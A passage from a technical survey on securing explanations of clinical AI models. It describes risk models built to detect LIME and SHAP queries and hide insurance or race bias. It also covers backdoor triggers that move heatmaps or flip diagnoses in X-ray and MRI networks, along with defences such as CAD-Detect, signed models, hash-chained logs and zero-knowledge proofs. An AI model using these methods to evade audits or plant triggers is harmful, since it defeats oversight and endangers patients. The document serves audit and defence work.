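Anani and colleagues mention medical imaging as a use for their method but did not test it on scans. There appears to be no published test of certified heatmaps on clinical images, although a less prominent one may exist. A useful test would group expert-outlined lesions by size and contrast, then report how often the certified marks cover the lesion and how often the software certifies the lesion as unmarked. It should also add the noise to the archived file before any preprocessing, so that the guarantee covers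 preprocessing as well as the model.

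## Patient risk models built to mislead the explanation method

A supplier can design the model itself to mislead the explanation method. This is easiest with risk models that use patient records, because the most common explanation methods run these models on artificial patients. If a model gives biased answers for real patients and harmless answers for artificial ones, its explanations will look harmless.

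Suppose a hospital offers home visits after discharge to the patients with the highest predicted risk of readmission. The vendor's model secretly ranks patients by insurance status, favouring the privately insured because they are more profitable. When a hospital committee asks why a patient scored high, the explanation's bar chart puts previous admissions at the top and shows nothing for insurance. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build such a model.

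### How LIME and KernelSHAP sample patients

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, need only the model's answers. Both create artificial records from the patient's record, run the model on each and fit a simple linear formula $g$ to the results:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\big[f(x')-g(x')\big]^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $x'$ is an artificial record, $f(x')$ is the model's output for it, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complicated formulas. The weight $\pi_x(x')$ sets how much each record counts. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. LIME gives more weight to records close to the patient's, while KernelSHAP uses weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

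In the version that Slack and colleagues tested, LIME scales every feature to a standard deviation of 1, then adds independent random noise with the same standard deviation to each. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, a 70-year-old woman's age may become 48 or 91. Her sex, coded as 0 or 1, may become 0.4, and her number of previous admissions may become negative. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, warn that such random records may not represent the patient at all.

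KernelSHAP fills gaps with values from reference records, so each value is plausible alone but the combination may be impossible. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, give the example of a large house with the price of a small one. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a record that combines a woman's maternity admission with a reference patient's prostate cancer. The reference records are often averages of groups of similar patients, and an average may not match any real patient.

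### A model with two sets of answers

Slack and colleagues' deceptive model has three parts: a biased model $f$, a harmless model $\psi$ and a detector that classifies each record as real or artificial. Its answer is

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector classifies } x \text{ as real,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To build the detector, the supplier generates artificial records from real ones, the same way LIME or KernelSHAP does, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the artificial records from the real ones. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on each record.

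In the readmission example, suppose $f$ uses only insurance status and $\psi$ uses only previous admissions. SHAP explains the prediction for a privately insured patient with three previous admissions by comparing that patient with a publicly insured one who has none.

| Record | Biased model alone | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference patient: public insurance, no admissions | 10% | 10% |
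| Artificial: private insurance, no admissions | 40% | 10% |
| Artificial: public insurance, three admissions | 10% | 40% |
| The patient: private insurance, three admissions | 40% | 40% |

With the biased model alone, switching to private insurance always adds 30 points, so insurance gets an attribution of 30 and admissions get 0. With the deceptive model, the same switch adds 10 − 10 = 0 points if insurance comes first and 40 − 40 = 0 if it comes second. Insurance gets 0 and admissions get all 30. The attributions still add up to the difference between the two patients, so checking the sum reveals nothing. (With only two features, both artificial records would pass for real patients. The detector needs records with many features, which fit together badly when the software mixes them.)

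SHAP gives insurance no credit here because $\psi$ also gives this patient 40%. If $\psi$ gave 25% for three admissions, the attributions would still have to add up to 30 points, and insurance would get 7.5 of them. This fixed total makes SHAP harder to fool than LIME.

### What the experiments found

Slack and colleagues used three nonmedical datasets, which covered criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), US communities and their crime rates, and German loan applicants. Each biased model based its decisions on a single sensitive feature, such as race. The harmless model used one decoy feature or a combination of two. The decoys were random numbers unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and loan payments relative to income in the third. The team built the models on 90% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

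The middle columns give the share of test cases in which the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to mislead SHAP still gave the same answer as the biased model on real records.

| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Biased answers kept (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
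| 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| 1,994 communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The models built against LIME kept the biased answer on every real record. Changing LIME's settings did not weaken the attack, and neither did using 5 or 15 reference groups for SHAP instead of the 10 the attacker expected. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so changing the method was more effective. A supplier who knows an auditor uses both could presumably train the detector on both kinds of artificial record, though Slack and colleagues do not report trying this.

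A model that decides by race alone is an extreme case, and a simple table of its decisions by race would expose it. A readmission model would more likely use insurance as one feature among dozens, which would make the bias less obvious in a similar table. It would also let the vendor disguise the model more convincingly, since $\psi$ could be the same model without insurance.

### Comparing the answers on real and artificial patients

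Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for the switch between the two models. An honest model applies the same rule to every record, so its answer for an artificial patient should usually match its answers for similar real patients. Their test, CAD-Detect, works as follows:

1. Collect real records that the supplier is unlikely to have used for training, and get the model's answer for each.
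2. Set 10% of these records aside. For each of them, find the 15 most similar records among the other 90%.
3. Score how well the model's answer fits those neighbours. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the largest distance to a neighbour with the same answer and $d_{\text{other}}$ the largest distance to one with the other answer, the score is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

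4. Generate artificial records around the records set aside, using the recipe of LIME or SHAP, and score them in the same way.
5. Raise an alarm if the artificial records score much lower than the real ones.

If no neighbour has the other answer, the software sets $d_{\text{other}}$ to infinity and the score is 1. If no neighbour has the same answer, the score is 0. For example, the score is 0 if the readmission model gives "low risk" for an artificial patient with private insurance and no previous admissions, but "high risk" for all 15 of the most similar real patients. Many such cases will set off the alarm.

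Carmichael and Scheirer calculate the difference between the areas under the two groups' cumulative curves, which amounts to the average score of the real records minus that of the artificial ones. They tested this measure on the same three datasets as Slack and colleagues. With SHAP, the gap was between −0.05 and 0.00 for honest models and between 0.12 and 0.25 for deceptive ones, so any alarm level between 0.00 and 0.12 separates them. With LIME, the highest gap for an honest model was 0.11 and the lowest for a deceptive one was 0.12.

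The margin in the LIME result is too small to be useful. The gaps varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between repeated runs, which is as large as the margin, and an auditor would have to choose the alarm level without knowing which models were honest. The SHAP result is much better, but it is based on three honest models that each followed a one-feature rule. A more complicated honest model may give erratic predictions for impossible patients and raise a false alarm.

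A companion algorithm, CAD-Defend, is meant to recover the true explanation. It discards artificial records with low scores and generates new ones until it has enough. This usually worked. On the defendants' data with two decoys, it raised the match between LIME's ranking and the features the model used from 0.10 to 0.31, the same level as without an attack. But on the communities data with one decoy, it brought the sensitive feature back only to second place in LIME's ranking.

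A hospital is well placed to run these tests because it has records of real patients that the vendor has never seen. The detector lost little accuracy when the researchers gave it only 10% of the defendants' data. The test's result stabilized after about 1,000 artificial records, whereas the explanation methods generate millions for a whole test set. However, a vendor may charge for each query, and a burst of similar records could reveal the audit. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest shuffling the queries so that records based on the same patient don't arrive together.

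They did not test a supplier who uses the harmless model only occasionally, which they expect to be harder to detect. The test also depends on the two models giving different answers. If removing insurance changes the answer for only 3% of patients, about 97% of the artificial records will fit their neighbours as well as before. The gap may then be too small to distinguish from noise, even though those 3% could be the patients who lose their home visits.

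### Making the artificial patients realistic

The attacker's detector cannot pick out artificial patients that look real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with programs that learn how features relate to each other and generate new records that follow those patterns. One program is a neural network that compresses records and reconstructs them with slight variations. Another follows the branches of decision trees to choose values that fit together. They also gave the attacker the same programs for training the detector, which makes the test more demanding. They report that realistic sampling made both methods harder to fool, and that IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values from real feature values without fitting a linear formula, was the most robust.

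Baniecki and Biecek list other defences that use the same principle, such as drawing replacement values from similar patients or letting experts rule out impossible combinations. A hospital could exclude combinations such as a male patient on the maternity ward, but someone would have to write the rules. Research on this attack has also largely kept to the original datasets. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used the same three, and *SHLIME* (2025), a later defence, reproduces Slack and colleagues' results on defendants for reference.

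Conditional Shapley values take realism further by changing what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey give the two definitions of the model's output when it has only the features in $S$:

$$v^{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X'_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v^{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

The marginal version, which KernelSHAP normally uses, fills in the absent features $\bar S$ with values from reference patients, whether or not those values fit the known ones. The conditional version avoids impossible patients by averaging the model's predictions over patients who share the known values, but it is hard to calculate because few patients share ten or twenty values with the patient being explained. The two versions agree in general only when the features are independent, which is rare in medicine.

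The conditional version has another drawback for an auditor, because it can split the credit between a feature the model uses and one it never uses. Suppose a model uses only insurance and predicts a 40% risk for privately insured patients and 10% for everyone else. Half the patients have private insurance, and they are the same patients who have a job. For a privately insured patient, the marginal version gives insurance all 15 points above the average of 25%. In the conditional version, knowing that the patient has a job already raises the expected prediction to 40%, so insurance and employment get 7.5 points each.

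### Giving the auditor the model

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values directly from the branches of a tree-based model. It needs the model file, and an auditor who has the complete file can look for a detector and a second model. But one common version of TreeSHAP computes exactly the values that KernelSHAP estimates, using the model's answers for impossible patients, so it would still produce a harmless-looking explanation for a deceptive model built entirely from trees.

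Even with full access, an auditor might find no separate detector, because a supplier could train a single neural network to imitate all three parts. The auditor could still run unlimited tests without the supplier noticing. An auditor with only a remote connection is in a much weaker position. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Merrer and Trédan in which detecting a service that faked its explanations took an impractically large number of queries.

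The auditor should also receive the reference data used to compute the explanation, or preferably supply it. In another study that Baniecki and Biecek describe, an attacker altered only this data, without changing a heart attack model. The explanation was a plot of how each feature affects the predicted risk, and the attacker could make it exaggerate or conceal the effect of the patient's sex.

The simplest test uses only real patients, because the supplier's bias has to affect them to serve any purpose. A hospital can match discharged patients of similar age, diagnosis and history who differ in insurance, and compare their scores. If the privately insured patients score 12 points higher on average, the committee has a reason to investigate, whatever the bar chart shows. The result is not proof of deception, because close matches may be scarce and an unmatched difference such as income could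 explain part of the gap.

### Unstable explanations from honest models

Explanations of patient risk models can also change even when nobody is trying to mislead. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, measured this on four public health datasets. They trained a random forest on each, explained its predictions with LIME and TreeSHAP, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the patient's record. The table gives the average total change in the attributions and the two methods' agreement on the most important features, measured by rank correlation.

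| Prediction task | Records | Change in LIME | Change in SHAP | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 26,284 | 0.0477 | 0.0002 | 0.46 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 0.0428 | 0.0132 | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.0422 | 0.0078 | 0.16 |
| Early diabetes | 520 | 0.0672 | 0.0002 | 0.66 |

SHAP changed less than LIME on every dataset, but the comparison overstates its advantage. A decision tree changes its output only when a value crosses a threshold. The early diabetes data consist mostly of yes-or-no symptoms coded as 0 and 1, and noise of 0.01 almost never moves a 0 past a threshold of 0.5. LIME also draws new random records on each run, and the measure does not separate that variation from the effect of the noise. The results are not evidence about KernelSHAP, which the researchers did not test and which also depends on sampling.

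Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is unlike anything in a clinic. It can turn a "no" for a diagnosis into 0.01, but it doesn't reproduce the variation between repeated blood tests. A hospital would learn more by changing creatinine by the laboratory's known measurement error and keeping the diagnoses fixed.

LIME's more basic problem on the retinopathy data is that its linear formula matched the random forest's yes-or-no answer for only 54% of patients, barely better than a coin toss. TreeSHAP reproduced the forest's scores exactly on all four datasets, which the researchers attribute to its design. It would also reproduce a deceptive model's scores exactly, because the attributions for that model also add up to its scores.

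Instability and deception therefore need different tests. Averaging LIME's explanations over 50 runs reduces random variation but does not remove a planted explanation. Di Martino and Delmastro describe a variant, DLIME, that replaces LIME's random records with a group of similar patients from the training data. This should reduce the variation and also make it harder for a detector to distinguish LIME's queries from real patients, although they present DLIME only as a way to make LIME more stable.

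A deceptive model can look unusually stable. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to exactly 0 and gave the decoy 0.42. Disagreement between LIME and SHAP is weak evidence of an attack on its own. A model built to fool LIME doesn't fool SHAP, so the two methods can disagree about it, but Qureshi and colleagues found agreement as low as 0.08 with an ordinary random forest.

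### Whether a vendor would bother

A vendor would arguably gain little from such a scheme. It could leave insurance out and use the patient's postcode, which carries much of the same information and looks unsuspicious on a chart. It could also choose convenient reference patients, as described earlier. Neither leaves evidence as damaging as code in the product that serves only to detect an audit. The deception can also be imperfect, since the models that Slack and colleagues built to fool SHAP failed to give the biased answer in 9% to 25% of real cases.

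The word "dieselgate" in Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's title refers to Volkswagen, which took this kind of risk when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleanly only during them, even though discovery was bound to be expensive. A deceptive risk model is far cheaper to build, because an off-the-shelf classifier can detect the explanation method's queries. The incentive would be strongest where a sale or an approval depends on the explanations and the auditor can only submit records and read the model's answers. A vendor would have little reason to take the risk for a bar chart that a busy clinician may only glance at.

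Carmichael and Scheirer note that a vendor might also alter its answers to unusual queries for reasons unrelated to bias, such as protecting patients' privacy or stopping competitors from copying the model. The explanations would then be wrong even though the vendor didn't intend to mislead the hospital, and CAD-Detect could raise the same alarm. An auditor who gets an alarm should therefore ask how the product handles unusual records before accusing the vendor of fraud.

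## Protecting the pipeline against hidden triggers and tampering

A deceptive risk model changes its behaviour when it detects an explanation method's artificial patients, while a model with a hidden trigger does so when the input contains a pattern that the attacker chose before training. Without that pattern, the model works normally, so it passes a hospital's acceptance tests. Two experiments on medical images tested what models with hidden triggers can do and how well existing checks find them.

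### A trigger that moves the heatmap

Fang and Choromanska (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, considered a user who downloads a network from an untrustworthy source. They trained networks so that a trigger in the image moves the heatmap without changing the diagnosis. In their medical experiments, they used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays, and networks that detect 14 diseases. The trigger was a moiré pattern, the faint wavy lines that appear when somebody photographs a computer screen.

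They tampered with six X-ray networks, two for each of three explanation methods. One network in each pair pushed the heat to the border of the image, and the other drained it from the pixels that had ranked highest. (VisualBackProp, one of the methods, traces activations back to the image without using gradients.)

| Explanation method and effect | Correct heatmaps without trigger | Altered heatmaps with trigger | Altered heatmaps after noise removal |
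|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, border | 99.9% | 83.7% | 17.5% |
| Grad-CAM, drained | 91.3% | 88.0% | 53.8% |
| Plain gradient, border | 99.0% | 75.0% | 19.6% |
| Plain gradient, drained | 94.0% | 63.1% | 27.1% |
| VisualBackProp, border | 100% | 94.0% | 15.7% |
| VisualBackProp, drained | 100% | 99.2% | 73.7% |

The average AUC on ordinary X-rays was 0.837 for the original network and between 0.822 and 0.837 for the tampered ones, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. The rows are not strictly comparable because the researchers set a separate threshold for each method and effect to decide when a heatmap counted as altered.

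Two of the four existing defences that Fang and Choromanska tried worked in some cases, so their conclusion that none was effective is too strong. Activation clustering, which sorts images by the network's internal activity, separated X-rays with and without the trigger almost perfectly when the attack targeted Grad-CAM. It failed for the other two explanation methods, and it needs images that contain the trigger, which a hospital would not have if it received only the model's weights. Noise removal cut the border attacks to below 20% but lowered AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. It did not help on bird photographs, where the trigger was a common photo filter. Neural Cleanse found nothing because it relies on the trigger changing the predictions, and this trigger does not. Fine-pruning, which removes the least active neurons, did not reliably remove the attack.

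The consistency checks and adversarial tests described earlier would probably miss such a trigger too, because they use noise, rotations and small changes, and would produce the attacker's pattern only by chance.

Fang and Choromanska also did the reverse, making the heatmap correct only when the pattern was present. They propose using the pattern as a key that gives authorised users correct heatmaps. A vendor could also use it to show auditors better heatmaps than clinicians see.

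### A trigger that changes the diagnosis

Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether heatmaps would reveal a trigger that changes the diagnosis. In the attack they studied, someone tampers with the training images and their labels. They put a trigger in about 10% of the training images, labelled those images as diseased, and trained a ResNet-50 network on the full training set.

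| Trigger | Images | Test accuracy | Trigger worked | What the heatmaps revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible change to the black background | Brain MRI | 100% | 100% | Plain gradient marked the background, but Input × Gradient and Guided Grad-CAM did not |
| Slight warping of the whole image | Brain MRI | 97% | 96% | No clear sign |
| Pen marks on the skin | Skin photographs | 95% | 96% | All three methods marked the pen |

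The background trigger also worked every time on two other types of network. Input × Gradient probably missed it because a background pixel is almost black, so its gradient times its value is close to zero however much the model relies on that pixel.

The plain gradient map marked the background even in an ordinary scan with a tumour and no trigger, so a hospital might notice something odd without knowing the trigger. But the researchers knew where to look, and they report no heatmaps from an untampered network for comparison.

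Nikulins and colleagues write that poisoning "as little as 10%" of the data is enough. They took this rate from earlier studies and didn't test lower ones, so 10% isn't necessarily the minimum.

Even without an attacker, a model can learn to rely on the pen marks that clinicians draw for their own use if they are more common in one diagnosis. In the researchers' selection, 294 of the 335 photographs with pen marks showed benign lesions, which the team deliberately relabelled as malignant.

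### Where the data and weights came from

Both attacks happen before the hospital receives the model, so the first control is a record of provenance. For each training image, the developer records the source, the person who labelled it and a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes completely if a single pixel changes. For the weights, the developer records any public network they started from and the data used for further training.

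With this record, the developer can detect images altered or relabelled after the original check. If one contributor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can also find everything that person supplied and retrain without it. The record does not reveal tampering that happened before the developer first hashed the images.

Counting visible artefacts by diagnosis and source partly fills this gap. Nikulins and colleagues found pen marks, rulers, date stamps and black borders in the skin photographs. A table of these counts would show that nearly all the photographs with pen marks had the same label, but would not reveal an invisible change to the background.

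### Signed model files

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. For a model $M$, the developer computes the hash $H(M)$ and signs it with the secret key to get $s$. Anyone with the matching public key can then check

$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(\text{public key},\,H(M),\,s\big)=\text{true}.$$

A model usually consists of several files, so the signing software first writes a manifest that lists each file with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Google (2025) says the purpose of signing is to confirm that the model in use "is exactly the model that was created by the developers".

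Signing the model's weights stops an intruder or a maintenance contractor from replacing them unnoticed, provided the server checks the signature every time it loads the model. The hospital should also record the hash of the version it approved, because a vendor's unannounced update would carry a valid signature too.

A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. If $M'$ contains a hidden trigger and the vendor signs $H(M')$, the check returns "true", because it depends only on the bytes of the file. The vendor may not know about the trigger if it built the product on a public network that someone else had tampered with. The signature would still show which company to hold responsible.

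A software bill of materials lists every component of the product with its version, including the image and explanation libraries. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the hospital can check whether its product is affected. If someone alters a component but keeps its name, the list does not reveal the change unless it also includes hashes.

Model signing is recent. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF lists Google's Kaggle as another platform that has integrated the format. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) gives separate guidance for model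 producers and users. All of this concerns general platforms, and there appear to be no public figures on how many medical AI vendors sign their models.

### Fixed settings for the explanation method

A signed model can still produce different heatmaps if somebody changes the settings of the explanation method. Grad-CAM depends on the layer. Integrated Gradients depends on a baseline image, often a black one, as *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) notes. It adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline $b$ to the real image $x$:

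$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

A dark pixel with a value of 0.1 and an average gradient of 3 along the path gets an attribution of (0.1 − 0) × 3 = 0.3 with a black baseline. With a white baseline and the same average gradient, it gets (0.1 − 1) × 3 = −2.7. A completely black pixel always gets zero with a black baseline, so this common choice would largely hide a trigger in the background of a brain scan.

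The vendor should put the explanation settings in a file and sign it together with the model. The file should contain the method, the library version, the layer, the baseline, the number of samples and the colour scale. Methods that use random numbers, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, also need a fixed seed, which is the number the software uses to generate the random numbers. If the vendor can choose a new seed for each patient, it can try many seeds and keep the explanation that suits it best. Deriving the seed from the hash of the image removes that choice and still lets an auditor repeat the calculation.

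Fixing the settings prevents changes after approval, but the hospital still has to check during approval that the vendor hasn't chosen misleading ones.

### Separate access rights

Hospitals have historically been careless about access to images. According to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020), DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images, did not let a workstation identify its user to the archive until 2004. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers.

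The usual remedy is least privilege, which gives each account only the rights its job requires. In an explanation pipeline, the archive's administrator could move images but would not hold the key that signs overlays. The AI server could create overlays but not change stored ones. The vendor's engineer could install a model only after the hospital approved its hash, and none of the three could edit the log.

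With this arrangement, someone with one stolen password can't alter an explanation and also remove the evidence. Two insiders could still do both by cooperating, as could one administrator who controls all the accounts, a setup common in small hospitals.

### Signed images and overlays

Hospitals can encrypt the connection between a scanner and the archive, but this protects an image only in transit. DICOM's *Supplement 41* added digital signatures to the standard so that a system could check a stored image for tampering at any time.

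The machine or program that creates a file can add a creator signature. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the standard, makes this signature optional and lists what it must cover. The list includes the pixels, any overlay, and the identifiers of the study and the series, but not the patient's name or number. An insider could change the name on a scan without invalidating a signature that covers only the minimum, so a hospital should ask vendors to include the patient's details in the signature.

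A clinician who approves an image can add an authorization signature. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), this signature covers the pixels, the overlay and any values the clinician could check on the screen. This is the better protection against an insider who swaps an overlay after a missed diagnosis, because it preserves what the clinician saw. But every clinician needs a personal certificate, and signing adds a step to each reading.

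Both signatures have weaknesses:

- An attacker can simply delete a signature. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that this works wherever signed and unsigned images are both in use.
- Certificates typically last a few years, while hospitals keep images for much longer. A trusted timestamp can prove that a signature existed before its certificate expired, but timestamps expire too.
- A system that forwards an image may have to replace the original signature. NEMA tells it to remove signatures that formatting changes may have invalidated, and to sign what it was able to verify on receipt. The signature on the final copy may then come from the archive and not the scanner.
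- The standard still permits MD5 and SHA-1, two old hash functions for which researchers have produced different files with the same hash. NEMA itself notes that MD5's inventors don't recommend it. Hospitals should require SHA-256 or stronger.

Watermarks, which hide information in the pixels, are harder to remove than signatures, but they degrade the image and have no common standard. Eichelberg and colleagues add that a network trained on images with and without watermarks might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease, so the watermark could become an accidental trigger.

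Few hospitals seem to use DICOM signatures. Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most imaging devices did not support them, and described a small gateway computer that signs images on their way to the archive. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* quotes an expert who blames manufacturers for not implementing the standard's security features, and *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* also says many protective measures are not in common use. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents creator signatures in a free toolkit, so the software is available. Adoption may have improved in recent years, but there seems to be no newer count.

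### A display that refuses the wrong overlay

The last control is the program that displays scans to the clinician. It should show an overlay only if the overlay has a valid signature from the hospital's AI server, its patient and image identifiers match the open scan, and the approved model version produced it. Otherwise, the program should show the scan with a visible warning instead of the overlay.

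These checks catch swapped overlays and outdated ones left by ordinary bugs, but not a wrong overlay that the AI server produced and signed. They are also useless if somebody has altered the display program.

If most files lack signatures, staff will learn to ignore the constant warnings. A hospital could avoid this by first checking signatures only on AI overlays, which come from one or two servers, and leaving the many scanners of different ages for later.

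### The log entry for one heatmap

A log lets an auditor reconstruct an explanation long after the clinician saw it. This invented entry is for a chest X-ray, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Patient 88-204, study 5531, 14 March, 09:42 |
| Image | 7c1e… |
| Preprocessing script | 40ab… |
| Model | Version 3.2, b92f… |
| Explanation settings | Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer, diagnosis "nodule", d60e… |
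| Model's score | 0.12 |
| Raw heatmap | e835… |
| Overlay as displayed | 19d4… |
| Previous entry | a07b… |

A model gives an image a low score, but its heatmap marks a small nodule in the left lung, which the radiologist overlooks. When the patient develops cancer a year later, an insider replaces the stored heatmap with one that marks the heart, to hide that the AI had marked the nodule.

The auditor first computes the hash of the stored overlay and gets 52ff… instead of 19d4…, which exposes the swap. A careful insider would also have changed the log. To prevent this, each entry includes the hash of the one before. If $e_t$ is the content of entry $t$, its hash is

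$$h_t=H(h_{t-1}\,\|\,e_t),$$

where the double bar means joining the two pieces together. Changing one entry changes every later hash. The insider would have to rewrite a whole year of entries, and the result still wouldn't match a copy of the latest hash that the hospital had deposited elsewhere each night.

If an insider swaps the overlay before the server writes the log entry, the hashes will all still match. An auditor can also detect this kind of tampering by recomputing the heatmap independently. The auditor checks the archived X-ray against the logged hash, gets model version 3.2 directly from the vendor, and reruns everything on a separate computer with the logged settings. The new heatmap marks the nodule, while the stored overlay marks the heart.

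To recompute a heatmap, the hospital must keep old models and software for as long as a dispute could arise. It should also hash the decoded pixel values instead of the whole file, because the DICOM standard allows systems to change how a file stores its values. Recomputation won't reveal a hidden trigger, because the model will produce the same misleading heatmap again.

Checking hashes takes so little compute that it can be done for every case. Recomputing a random 1% of cases usually finds widespread faults but misses isolated ones. If 500 overlays are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. If an insider swapped only five, the chance is about 5%, so disputed cases always need to be recomputed.

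### When an honest recomputation differs

Two computers can produce slightly different heatmaps from the same image and model. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and different types of processor split them differently.

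The smallest difference changes the hash completely. The auditor should therefore require exact matches for the image, the model, the settings and the stored files, but allow a tolerance $\tau$ between the logged heatmap $g$ and the recomputed one $g'$:

$$\max_i|g_i-g'_i|\ \le\ \tau\,\max_i|g_i|.$$

This comparison needs the raw heatmap, so the hospital has to store it along with its hash. To choose $\tau$, the hospital can rerun a few hundred untouched cases on both machines. If the largest difference is 0.3% of the heatmap's peak, a tolerance of 1% allows for somewhat larger differences in other cases. A swapped overlay would usually differ by far more than 1%.

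The tolerance is relative to the peak because a fixed tolerance could miss tampering in heatmaps with low values. If it were fixed at 0.005, an attacker could rearrange a heatmap whose values never exceed 0.004 and still pass the check. A display that stretches the colours would then show the forgery in bright red.

Plain gradient maps need more care. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions, so a rounding error can occasionally change parts of the map substantially. A mismatch should prompt a second look at the case before anyone accuses an insider of tampering.

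### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Recomputation requires the model, which many vendors refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof can remove this requirement. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) defines it as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement has the form $C(x,w)=y$, where $C$ is a public calculation, $x$ and $y$ are its public input and result, and $w$ is secret. For a risk model, $x$ would be the patient's record, $y$ the prediction and explanation, and $w$ the model's weights.

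*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for LIME. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a string that ties the owner to one set of weights without revealing them. For each query, the owner then returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed weights and the agreed settings.

LIME depends on random records. To keep either side from steering the result, the owner commits to one random number in advance, the customer sends another with the query, and the software generates the records from their sum.

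The proof also avoids repeating the fit of LIME's linear formula. The owner supplies a solution $w$ with an error of $l(w)$, and a second calculation gives a value $d$ that the best possible error $l(w^*)$ can't fall below. Then

$$l(w)-l(w^*)\ \le\ l(w)-d.$$

If the error is 5.02 and the lower limit is 5.00, the solution's error is within 0.02 of the lowest possible. Checking this is easier than finding the solution again, and the check allows for the rounding these proofs require.

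| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

BorderLIME looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes, then explains that point. The figures are for small neural networks and one choice of LIME's settings. Creating a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes across all the settings.

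A hospital could easily meet these computing requirements for a disputed risk score, but the models tested were tiny. They predicted things such as credit risk and had two layers of 16 units, at most 23 input features and fewer than a thousand learned parameters, whereas an X-ray network has millions. Yadav and colleagues didn't test image models or heatmaps, so the computation needed for radiology is unknown. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to prove that an output came from a committed model, in exchange for a small probability of error. Its method covers the model's outputs but not explanations.

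ExpProof would prevent a vendor from using one model for predictions and another for explanations. It would not expose the deceptive risk models in the previous section, because the detector, the biased model and the harmless one can all be parts of a single committed model. LIME would run correctly on that model and return a harmless-looking explanation with a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupted model defeats ExpProof, and say that preventing this would require a proof of how the owner trained the model.

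### What detailed explanations give away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the prediction and the explanation, but the explanation can reveal a lot by itself. For example, a linear risk model with 20 features, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, has 20 weights and a constant. Working them out from exact scores alone takes 21 well-chosen queries, but one query is enough if it also returns the plain gradient, because the gradient is $w$ and the score then gives $b$. Each query reveals less about a neural network, but each gradient map of a ReLU network still reveals the exact slope of one of its linear pieces.

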